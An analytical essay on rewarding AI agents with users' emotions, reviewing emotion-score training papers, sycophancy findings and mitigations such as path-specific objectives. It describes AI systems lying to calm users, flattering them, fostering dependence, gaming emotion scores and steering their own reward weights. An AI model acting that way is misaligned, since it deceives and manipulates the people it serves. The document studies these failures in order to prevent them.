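Confusion is unpleasant too, but it can help people learn. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which learners discussed scientific reasoning in three-way conversations. The experiments tested the theory that confusion caused by contradictions, anomalies or wrong information is beneficial if it is appropriately induced and the learner can regulate and resolve it.

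Lehman's *Promoting Learning by Inducing and Scaffolding Cognitive Disequilibrium and Confusion* describes an animated tutor that sometimes told learners their correct answers were wrong. Learners reported that this confused them, and under certain conditions it improved their ability to apply what they had learned to new situations. However, the method of inducing confusion matters. *Not all confusion is productive* (Denton, Sullins and colleagues, 2019) compared a lecture with three such methods: deep questions, tests during the lesson and scenarios in which something breaks down.

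*Aura*'s reward is negative whenever the reader is Confused, so it penalises confusion that is about to lead to understanding as much as confusion that leads nowhere. A designer could fix much of this by giving learning a separate weight in the utility function. That wouldn't help the tenant, because her anger is valuable as information about her own situation.

### Two users who are equally calm

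Two users discover they have missed the deadline to renew a work permit. One assistant finds out that the office accepts late applications and spends three days helping its user submit one. The other falsely tells its user that the office has extended the deadline. Both users end up equally calm, so a utility over the resulting emotion gives both outcomes the same value.

An agent that plans ahead might avoid the lie because of what happens later. Suppose a day of anxiety is worth −10 and a calm day 0. With the honest assistant, the user is anxious for three days. With the other one she is calm for 30 days, then finds out the truth and is anxious for 20. Without discounting, honesty has a total of −30 and the lie −200. With a discount factor of 0.95 per day, the totals are

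$$\text{Honest help: } -10\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx -28.5$$

$$\text{Lie: } -10 \sum_{t=30}^{49} 0.95^t \approx -27.5$$

and the agent lies.

A hedonist would rightly blame the discounting. To test whether the route to a good mood matters in itself, we need a falsehood that never comes to light. Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. He then imagined a second man who has the same experiences, but whose family and colleagues are deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think the first man has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that moral judgements distort the comparison, because the life in touch with reality also contributes something to the world.

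That reply is weaker in smaller cases. Suppose two women each wrote to an estranged father who died soon afterwards, and each wants to know whether he read the letter. The first woman's assistant finds a nurse's note saying that he did. The second woman's assistant invents such a note, and nobody ever finds out. Neither woman contributes more to the world than the other. Desire satisfactionism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes, can help explain the difference. On this view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The first woman got the knowledge she wanted, while the second only thinks she did.

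A rule against false statements wouldn't be enough, since an assistant can mislead people by agreeing with them or by mentioning only the reassuring facts. Ifländer and colleagues cite a formal result by Chandra and colleagues (2026) that a flattering chatbot can draw even a perfectly rational user into a spiral of delusion, and can do so without making anything up.

People may also care who comforts them. The title of the preprint *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its main finding. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes research in which daily texts with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness over time, while chats with a highly supportive AI program did not. A utility function based only on how pleasant each conversation felt could easily miss that difference.

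### Influence that a user asks for

A nervous speaker asks an assistant to calm her down before a talk. She knows what it is trying to do, can judge whether it is working, and can tell it to stop. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives a contrasting example. A user writes that she feels alone, and a chatbot with a hidden aim of making her dependent offers to be the one place she comes to, since it knows she is introverted. This user's mood may improve as much as the speaker's, but she hasn't agreed to the chatbot's aim and has no reason to suspect it.

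Asking the user afterwards whether she minds may not settle a doubtful case, because people's preferences change through their relationship with an AI system (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*). After six months of flattery, a user may approve of flattery because she has been flattered. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, although she may not yet understand what she is agreeing to.

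Kirk and colleagues define "social reward hacking" as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of her long-term psychological well-being. Neither the user nor the system has to intend this. Shen and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers her away from rational thinking. They treat manipulation as a matter of degree, and separately judge whether it is wrong by who benefits, how vulnerable the user is and whether she can undo the result.

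Ifländer and colleagues define "affective harm" as occurring when an AI system affects a person's emotions in a way that lowers her well-being, undermines her emotional autonomy, impairs her ability to regulate her own feelings, or affects her ability to act as herself. It counts as harm whether or not she recognises it.

Applied to three cases, the definitions give different answers:

| Case | Social reward hacking (Kirk) | Manipulation (Shen) | Affective harm (Ifländer) |
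|---|---|---|---|
| **A companion app that openly aims for long chats flatters a user, who becomes lonelier** | Yes | Doubtful, since it doesn't hide its aim | Yes |
| **An assistant secretly plays on a user's guilt to make her phone a friend, and she is glad she did** | No, if it serves her long-term well-being | Yes, but perhaps not wrong | Yes, if it undermines her emotional autonomy |
| **Software takes a user's grief for anger and gains nothing from the mistake** | No | No | Yes |

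Only Ifländer and colleagues count a mistaken reading of the user's emotions as a harm, and they compare it to gaslighting. The comparison seems too strong for a single error that the user can correct, but less so for software that misreads the same group of people every day. They also criticise Kirk and colleagues for asking how systems should relate to users rather than which emotional effects no system should be allowed to have.

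The sharper disagreement is over the user's own judgement. Kirk and colleagues would let an AI cause a user short-term discomfort to help her grow, for example by holding back help so that she doesn't lose a skill, but they would have it try to change her behaviour only if she seeks this. Ifländer and colleagues argue that a user can be content and still be worse off, because a system may have reshaped her feelings until they no longer reflect her own history and values. This is surely possible, but it leaves somebody else to decide which of her feelings are really hers. Ifländer and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good way to measure this, and that users' reports at the time can't be the only evidence.

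Software for detecting manipulative tactics doesn't solve this problem. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The results of existing manipulation detection methods didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. The study measured beliefs rather than moods, but a designer should expect a similar problem with moods.

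### The harm in leaving moods alone

An agent should sometimes try to change how a user feels. A good tutor who sees that a student is about to give up does more than set the next problem, and a good carer tries to calm a frightened patient. Kirk and colleagues mention users whose AI companions ease their loneliness, and cite work suggesting that this support can help prevent suicide. Ifländer and colleagues count it as a harm when chatbots respond badly to people in crisis. An agent that ignores users' feelings still affects them, but without considering how.

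Dementia care also shows why an emotion's aptness can't settle whether to cause it. A woman with dementia asks where her husband is, years after his death. If her carer tells her he died, she will grieve as though for the first time, forget, and ask again tomorrow. Her grief would be apt every time, but few carers would think it right to keep causing it. A carer can often avoid lying too, by asking her to talk about him.

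### What the utility would have to include

A utility that tracked the user's good would need more than her mood after the action. It would also need:

- what the emotion is about, and whether the situation warrants it
- whether she can do anything about the situation, and whether the emotion is helping her to do it
- how strong the emotion is and how long it has lasted
- whether the agent changed her mood by improving the situation, by telling her something true or by misleading her
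- what kind of influence she wanted before it began, and whether she knew about it

For the user with the work permit, part of the utility might look like this (the numbers are again illustrative):

| | User calm | User anxious |
|---|---|---|
| **Application submitted** | 0 | −10 |
| **Not submitted, but she still can** | −20 | −12 |
| **Permit refused for good** | −15 | −25 |

Calm is better than anxiety by 10 in the top and bottom rows, but worse by 8 in the middle row, where anxiety might get her to apply. A weighted sum can't produce this pattern, so the utility needs a term that depends on both mood and the state of the application, like the $kLE$ term for learning and mood.

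Even this table would give the two women with the letters the same value, so the utility needs a separate penalty for comfort that depends on deception. It should use the wishes the user had before the agent acted, because the agent can't change those. If it counted her approval afterwards, the agent would have an incentive to shape that approval.

Facial expressions don't reveal most of these facts. A camera might detect that the tenant is angry, but the agent would have to read the lease to know whether her anger is apt.

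## Emotion scores as training rewards for language models

The arithmetic tutor uses a table of utilities to work out which action has the highest expected utility. When a language model is trained on an emotion score, it writes replies, a program scores the user's reaction, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more probable. The score is the utility during training. Afterwards, the model follows a policy made up of whatever ways of replying earned high scores, without calculating expected utilities.

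Training typically looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the start of a conversation, $y$ is the model's side of it and $r$ is the score. The second term penalizes moving too far from the original model. The formula doesn't depend on why a reply scored well. In the explain-or-flatter example, an assistant could learn to flatter because flattery scored higher, without any model of what flattery does to people.

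One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the same conversation several times and compares each score with the group's average. If four attempts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the first two attempts more probable and the other two less so. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each score with a learned prediction instead.

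### A simulated user with a score out of 100

At the Chinese company Tencent, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the feelings of simulated users. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user. It receives a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. Each conversation then goes as follows:

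1. The model in training replies to the user's message.
2. The simulator reasons in writing about how this character would feel about the reply, and moves an emotion score up or down between 0 and 100.
3. The simulator writes the character's next message to fit the new score.
4. The cycle repeats until the conversation reaches its turn limit or the score falls to 0. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

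A conversation that ends at 80 therefore earns 0.8 even if the character was miserable for most of it.

Wang and colleagues tested the results on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses the same kind of simulated user in 100 new emotional-support conversations, and on ordinary chat, which was not part of the training. A conversation fails if its final score is below 10.

| Model | Support: score | Support: failed | Chat: score | Chat: failed |
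|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B before training** | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| **PPO** | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| **PPO with reasoning** | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| **GRPO** | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |
| **GRPO with reasoning** | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |
| **OpenAI o3** | 62.7 | 14% | 83.0 | 9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 | 11% |

The best trained model scored close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of mid-2025, on emotional support. Training raised its support score by 66 points and its chat score by only 24. It beat o3 by 16.5 points on support but trailed it by 21 in chat, so the training seems to have taught a narrower skill than good conversation. Its mathematics score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

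In the versions with reasoning, the model writes out its thoughts before each reply, and output that breaks this format receives no reward. Reasoning added 17.5 points under PPO but only 3.7 under GRPO. Without reasoning, models tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you".

Training on harder simulated users did not produce better models. These users never revealed their hidden intentions, and their emotion scores rose after 33% of a sample of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the easier users. Models trained on the harder users with PPO scored 66.4 with reasoning and 19.8 without. Even when tested on the harder users, models with reasoning scored higher if they had trained on the easier ones (59.6 versus 44.7). Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from, which is plausible, but the easier users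 could also respond well to general encouragement that ignored what they wanted. The comparison shows which simulated users are easier to learn from, but real people may resemble the harder ones.

Training also made praise more common, while advice stayed rare. Replies that Wang and colleagues classify as "deep empathy" became about eight times as frequent in the best version. They describe these changes as a move to genuine empathy, but their category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself, which a language model would have to make up. They also found that the model wasn't raising its score simply by writing longer replies, though this rules out only one way of gaming the score.

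### What "verifiable" means

Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes the reward $R$, which is 1 if the checker accepts a response, from the correctness $c$, which is 1 if the response is right. A "hack" is a wrong response that the checker accepts ($R = 1$ and $c = 0$).

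In arithmetic the two quantities are distinct, because 42 and 9 share a factor whatever the checker outputs. A simulated user has no $c$, since the character's mood is whatever number the simulator outputs. Wang and colleagues justify the term "verifiable" by pointing out that each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the character, the conversation and the goal. This reasoning makes the score easier to inspect, but it shows how the simulator reached the number, not whether a person would feel that way. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a companion model on the sum of an empathy score and a human-likeness score, treats its task as non-verifiable, which seems the better description of both papers' tasks.

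DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulator for training and testing, and the training and test characters had the same eight hidden intentions. The score of 79.2 therefore shows that the model can please new characters played by the simulator used to train it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the emotion score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, but that evidence comes from using the score as a test. The correlation may not hold once a model has been trained to raise the score.

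An independent judge can reveal this kind of problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were trained to answer medical and science questions using scores from a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. A separate panel graded the same answers. The scores from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, but the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A judge that agreed with the panel more often reduced the problem but did not remove it.

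The emotion score also may not measure whether a conversation helps the user. The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 define it as a mixture of feeling and participation, meaning whether the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. A widower might enjoy talking to an assistant while his grief stays the same. An assistant that persuaded a lonely user to stop chatting and phone her sister might do her good but lose points for engagement.

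### A better reaction than the alternatives

LUSTER, the system in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, helps users find information and make bookings. Its reward, which compares the simulated user's reactions to several alternative replies, is the "emotion advantage":

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{M(\tilde{e}) - \mathbb{E}[M(\tilde{e})]}{\sigma(M(\tilde{e}))}$$

where $M$ turns the predicted emotion $\tilde{e}$ into +1, 0 or −1, and the average and standard deviation are over the alternative replies.

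Suppose one reply leaves an angry customer neutral and three others leave him angry. The neutral reaction then scores 1.73. If three replies leave a customer cheerful and a fourth leaves him neutral, the same neutral reaction scores −1.73. The training therefore doesn't penalize the system because a customer was already in a bad mood. If every reply gets the same reaction, the training discards the comparison.

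Rewarding only the emotion advantage can make the system worse at its job. Average simulated sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.327 without emotion training to 0.404 with it, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, and missing or invented details became more common. A simulated customer could be pleased with a reply that contained wrong information. When training also rewarded completing the task, the completion rate rose to 58.0%, with sentiment at 0.352. The drop in completed tasks may depend on the model. With a different language model, training on sentiment alone raised the completion rate from 47.2% to 49.8%.

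Paid participants also used the system to complete assigned tasks, then said whether it had given them all the information for the task and rated their own feelings from 1 to 5. The average feeling rating was 4.22 for LUSTER and 4.05 for the version without emotion training. About 90 of 99 participants reported success with LUSTER, compared with 86 of 98 for the other version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper marks LUSTER's results as significantly better only than those of an older system.

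Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the emotion reward, because the two versions also differed in whether training rewarded task success. LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 73% of its conversations with these participants, against 53% for the other version, which alone could have made users happier. The test is still valuable because people reported how they felt. They also wrote much shorter requests than the simulated users did.

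### Anger and trust after every reply

*EIBench* covers four kinds of situations, a wider range than emotional support alone. A user may be upset about something outside the conversation, angry about a mistake the model made, or pressing the model to do something it should refuse. In the fourth kind, the model has to build rapport with a stranger.

The simulator has two scales from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. Each scenario has its own values on both scales for the start, a realistic success and a clear failure. Suppose a user's anger starts at 80, success is 30 and failure is 100. Ending at 55, halfway to success, gives a score of 0.5, and ending at 90, halfway to failure, gives −0.5. The relationship score is calculated the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

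A final reward doesn't identify which replies helped, so training also uses the change in emotion score after each reply, minus the average change for the conversation. If the score changes by 0.08, −0.04 and 0.02 after three replies, the average is 0.02 and the adjusted values are 0.06, −0.06 and 0. These values add up to zero, so they shift credit between replies without raising the conversation's total reward. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 100 means full success. It reached −4.9 without the reward for each reply, and +10.0 with that reward but without subtracting the average.

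*EIBench* also tests the trained models with a simulator that had no part in the training:

| Model | Training simulator: before | After | Other simulator: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | −22.4 | +22.4 | −23.7 | +16.6 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | +3.4 | +28.7 | +5.8 | +18.9 |

The smaller model kept about 90% of its gain with the new simulator, which suggests that most of what it learned was not specific to the training simulator. The larger model kept only about half. It started from a higher score, so perhaps more of its gain came from learning what the training simulator scored highly.

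Training also raised the 8B model's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 16.3 to 28.7, with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulator. Wang and colleagues' model started at a similar score and reached 79.2. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and training scenarios, but much of the difference could be because Wang and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own simulator.

Simulators also favour the model they run on. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. Apart from this bias, the simulators mostly agreed with each other and with a human comparison based on more than 4,000 judgements. The human comparison covered only the 15 existing models, so it can't show whether people would prefer a model after it was trained on the score.

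All 15 models scored below zero when the user pressed for something the model should refuse. Training brought the 8B model from −21.4 to +0.2 in these scenarios. It may have learned to refuse more kindly, but the score depends only on the user's emotion and the relationship, with no separate term for whether the model refused. If giving in would please the simulated user, and nothing in the character's instructions prevented this, it would raise the score.

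### Users who want to hear that they were right

Of Wang and colleagues' 500 training characters, 66 want the model to agree that they were not at fault and another 57 want praise for what they did, a total of 123 (24.6%). In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reported the same percentage for characters who privately want validation and tested what a model learns from these characters.

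They trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same environment and varied the share of these characters from 0% to 50%. Then they gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two other language models checked whether each reply told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault. These labels closely matched human annotators' labels.

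The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers barely changed that rate. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training, endorsement rose by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to the other.

A simple calculation shows how a minority can have this effect. Suppose a share $q$ of at-fault users want validation. Endorsing them earns 90 from these users and 50 from the others, while naming their fault earns 20 and 60. If the model can't tell the users apart, the average rewards are

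$$\text{Endorse: } 90q + 50(1-q) = 50 + 40q$$

$$\text{Name the fault: } 20q + 60(1-q) = 60 - 40q$$

Endorsing everyone scores better once $q$ exceeds 1/8, although most users would rather hear the truth. These numbers are illustrative. In practice the rewards vary between conflicts, so endorsement would rise gradually. Wang and colleagues hoped that a wide variety of users would reduce gaming of the score, but variety helps little here if one group has a strong preference and the others only a weak one.

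The trained models could still tell the two groups of posters apart. Zhang and colleagues measured this with $d' = z(H) - z(F)$ from signal-detection theory, where $H$ is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The original model endorsed 61% and 34%, respectively. A model that endorsed 75% and 49% would have about the same $d'$ but would endorse both groups more readily. Training had roughly this effect, and $d'$ stayed the same or rose slightly.

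Training raised the model's endorsement of at-fault posters by 13 points, and still by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. When training instead stated each user's goal, the model endorsed at least 96% of users seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was more critical of other users than the original model was. Stating users' goals therefore protects other users from undue endorsement, but those who want validation will rarely hear that they made a mistake.

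The emotion score is only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a rating of the whole conversation from a judge that couldn't see the user's goal and had no instructions about agreement. For posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none fell only from 17 points to 13. The judge could see how users reacted, so the users' preferences probably affected its ratings.

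Only the mix of users changed between the main training runs, so this is good evidence about cause. How far the effect extends is less certain, because most of the experiments used one small model, the training users were simulated, and the forum posts gave only one side of each conflict. A second model, from the Llama family, showed a similar rise, but so did one of its runs without validation-seekers. Other researchers had released models after similar training, and five of the six usable ones also endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more than their original versions did. Those models differed from the originals in several ways, so they can't show that validation-seekers were the cause. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly did not detect the change.

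### Approval and heavy use

Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the predicted reward. This reward estimates approval rather than emotion. A user may approve of an answer that upsets her, or dislike one that calms her down, so approval is at best indirect evidence of mood. But rewarding approval creates a similar incentive to please the user. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models learn to give higher scores to responses that mirror the user's views, and training then amplifies the agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

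In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated user feedback. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models learned to target susceptible users when those users' traits were visible. In later experiments, the model showed the same pattern when goals were stated, but instead became more agreeable with everybody when goals were hidden.

An April 2025 update to OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, to the point of validating implausible claims, according to work cited in *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of models in simulated emergency-care consultations. Training on approval would be expected to produce similar behaviour, but we can't tell from the behaviour alone which part of the training caused it.

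*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, gives some idea of what happens over a longer period. The researchers ran automated classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. The classifiers look for cues such as expressions of loneliness or signs of dependence, so they measure what people write or say, not how they feel. Most use was neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Of the more than 4,000 users surveyed, a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend.

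Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. For the same amount of use, voice conversations were associated with better well-being than text, but longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Very heavy users reported more signs of emotional dependence. The trial assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and instructions but let them decide how much to use it. Heavy use may have made some people more dependent, but people who were already lonely or dependent may also have used it more. These results matter for rewards that include engagement, such as Wang and colleagues' score, although enjoying one conversation isn't the same as spending hours a day talking to a chatbot.

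## Ways to limit the incentive to steer emotions

Training a language model on emotion scores rewards whatever raises the scores. In the explain-or-flatter example, an assistant rewarded for smiles flatters, because 92.5% of users smile after flattery and 62% after an explanation. However, 50% end up calm after flattery, compared with 70% after an explanation. A designer can cut or weaken the paths from the assistant's action to its utility, or leave them in place and monitor for bad results, but each option means losing something useful.

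### Rewarding fit, one step at a time

One remedy is to remove the user's later mood and later smile from the utility function. The designer writes a table that scores how well each reply suits the user's current mood, and the assistant counts only the score for the present step. The assistant then can't gain later utility by changing the user's next mood. If explaining to a frustrated user scores 1 and flattering her scores 0.3, the assistant explains, whether or not flattery would make her smile.

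The assistant now depends entirely on the table, so if the designer wrongly believed that flattery was best for frustrated people, it would flatter them every time. It also has no reason to prevent distress. An arithmetic tutor of this kind would leave a hard problem in place because it would count only the penalty for replacing it with an easier one.

The incentive can return if the designer selects among assistants by their long-run results. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), reuses a simulation in which programs recommend articles and learn from immediate clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best programs replace the worst. By default, the programs gradually encourage users with predictable tastes to become even more predictable. Similarly, if a company trained its assistants one reply at a time but kept the version whose users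 smiled most over a month, it would favour versions that had changed those users.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to plan ahead without this incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to define a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and moods seem to qualify too. The agent evaluates each action as if the delicate variable had followed its natural course, meaning the course it would have taken under some default action $\bar a$:

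$$EU_{\text{ordinary}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad EU_{\text{path-specific}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

Here $Z_a$ is the value the variable takes after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value it would have taken after the default.

Suppose the default is to say nothing, which leaves 40% of users calm and smiling at the usual rates, 80% for calm users and 20% for frustrated ones. The designer can then cut different paths:

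| What earns a utility of 1 | What the designer cuts | Explain | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A calm user** | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **A calm user** | Every effect on mood | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **A smile** | Nothing | 0.62 | 0.925 |
| **A smile** | Every effect on mood | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| **A smile** | Every effect on smiles | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| **A smile** | Only the direct effect on smiles | 0.62 | 0.50 |

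In the second row, the assistant has no reason to prefer explaining, although explaining calms more people. The objective replaces the resulting mood with the default one however the assistant changed it, so it removes the incentive to deliberately comfort users as well as the incentive to manipulate them. If the assistant also earned utility for solving the user's problem, it would still explain, and 70% of users would end up calm, but only as a side effect.

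The fourth row shows that protecting the wrong variable has almost no effect. Flattery can make people smile without first changing their mood, so an assistant rewarded for smiles will flatter even if it gets no credit for changing moods.

The last row seems to combine the advantages of both, because the assistant gets credit for smiles that come from a better mood but not for those that flattery produces directly. The general definition allows this because a designer can choose which arrows to keep. However, the designer then has to know how many flattered users are really calm, and the objective still doesn't distinguish a comforting truth from a comforting lie.

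An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to the protected variable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is protected, the agent goes the long way, but it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, if customers' anxiety were protected, a sales assistant that profits from it would have no incentive to make customers anxious, but it would still exploit those who already were.

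Estimating the natural course is difficult. A designer can simulate a trustworthy default policy, write a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold the variable at its present value. Holding it fixed is easiest but suits variables that change slowly, and frustration can pass in minutes. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effect, because nobody can observe a user who hears one reply while her mood follows the course it would have taken after another. A designer can calculate the effect with simulated users, whose moods can be read and reset, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the simulator.

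In the article simulation, all three options slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. This condition is hard to meet for moods, because a careless remark can spoil them.

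### A utility that stops rising

A designer who still wants the assistant to comfort users deliberately can cap the utility it assigns to their mood. Suppose frustration is worth 0, calm 1 and delight 2, and the users whom flattery soothes end up delighted rather than calm. Explaining then has an expected utility of 0.7 and flattery has 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the assistant flatters. If utility is capped at 1, delight is worth no more than calm, the expected utility of flattery drops to 0.5, and the assistant explains. The cap removes the incentive to push a mood above calm but leaves the incentive to end distress.

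Capping the emotion score is a much weaker limit. If one smile is enough to reach the cap, flattery still earns 0.925 and explaining earns 0.62. The agent has less reason to push the user's emotions to extremes, but the cap doesn't discourage it from using flattery to reach the maximum score.

A cap also does not guarantee that the agent stops. An assistant that is 95% sure a user's distress has ended can gain 0.02 in expected utility by sending another soothing message that raises this to 97%. A penalty of 0.05 per message would prevent that, but the assistant could then give up too early on someone who is still upset.

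The main drawback of capping utility at calm is that joy adds no more utility than calm does, which would be a strange choice for a game. The cap also leaves the agent with a full incentive to soothe the tenant whose anger might get her deposit back.

### Modelling the effect on expressions

If an agent gets utility from its belief about the user's mood, the designer can include the agent's own action in the observation model. Flattery still makes people smile, but the agent gives those smiles less weight as evidence of their mood, so it no longer mistakes flattery for the better way to calm them.

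The correction does not have to be exact. Suppose that in the model, 90% of calm users and 60% of frustrated ones smile after flattery, while the true rates are 95% and 90%. A smile then raises the estimated probability that the user is calm from 0.5 to 0.6, and no smile lowers it to 0.2. The average estimate after flattery is 0.925 × 0.6 + 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.57, which is below the 0.7 for explaining, so the assistant explains.

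This works less well for a language model, which can phrase flattery in endless ways. Suppose it tries ten styles that each leave half of users calm, but errors in the observation model make the average belief that a user is calm range from 0.4 to 0.75 across styles. Training will favour the style at 0.75 because the observation model overestimates calm most for that style. The more styles the language model tries, the more likely it is to find such an error.

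Good estimates require many reports of how people felt after each kind of reply. Even perfect estimates protect only against misleading signs, because a lie that really calms the user still earns full utility.

### Signals kept out of training

A designer can also collect evidence that the agent's utility function doesn't use, such as by asking users the next day how they felt when the conversation ended. This doesn't remove the incentive to steer emotions, so the assistant that earns utility from smiles will still flatter. But the designer would see that flattery produced more smiles and fewer calm users, and could withdraw that version.

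If 70% of users report being calm after an explanation and 50% after flattery, the designer needs about 93 reports on each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. If one user in ten answers, the designer has to ask about 930 users for each kind. The people who answer may also differ from the rest, especially if those who felt worst have stopped using the service.

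The delay before a survey matters too. The user whose assistant lied about her work permit was calm for 30 days before she found out, so a survey after a week would have counted the lie as a success. Ifländer and colleagues argue that many emotional harms build up over weeks or months, so checks on single replies miss them. They also count harm to third parties, such as the friends of a user who has become less willing to make up after an argument. A survey of users alone would miss this harm.

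Delayed reports can serve as an independent check only if the designer doesn't train on them, even though they may be the best evidence available. If they become the reward, the assistant has an incentive to influence them. Using them to choose among many versions of the assistant has the same effect, but more slowly.

### A weight that the user controls

Another option is to give the user control of the weight on her mood. Suppose the assistant's utility is $T + wE$, where $T$ is 1 if it solves the problem, $E$ is 1 for a smile, and the user sets $w$. If explaining solves 60% of problems and flattery 10%, then

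$$EU(\text{explain}) = 0.6 + 0.62w$$

$$EU(\text{flatter}) = 0.1 + 0.925w$$

The assistant flatters only if the weight $w$ is above about 1.64. Lowering $w$ weakens every path that reaches the utility through the smile, and setting it to zero removes them. Mood can still affect the utility through the task, as it does for the sales assistant with anxious customers.

An agent that can influence the setting has a separate incentive to change it. Raising $w$ from 1 to 2 adds 0.62 to the value of each explanation without making anybody happier, so an assistant that plans ahead could gain by persuading the user to raise it. If frustration were worth −10 and calm 0, the assistant could gain by persuading her to switch the weight off. The designer can prevent both by evaluating all the results of an action with the weight the user set beforehand, as in a path-specific objective that holds the setting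 fixed.

A user who enjoys flattery may also choose badly and turn the weight up. Most people will probably never change it, so the default still matters. Users can't adjust the weight in a language model already trained on emotion scores unless its designer trained it to follow different weights.

The nearest legal parallel may be China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. They require services to let users switch off personalised recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide to Chinese AI regulation. Switching off personalisation is cruder than setting a weight, but users can understand it without knowing what a unit of mood is.

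### What the EU AI Act prohibits

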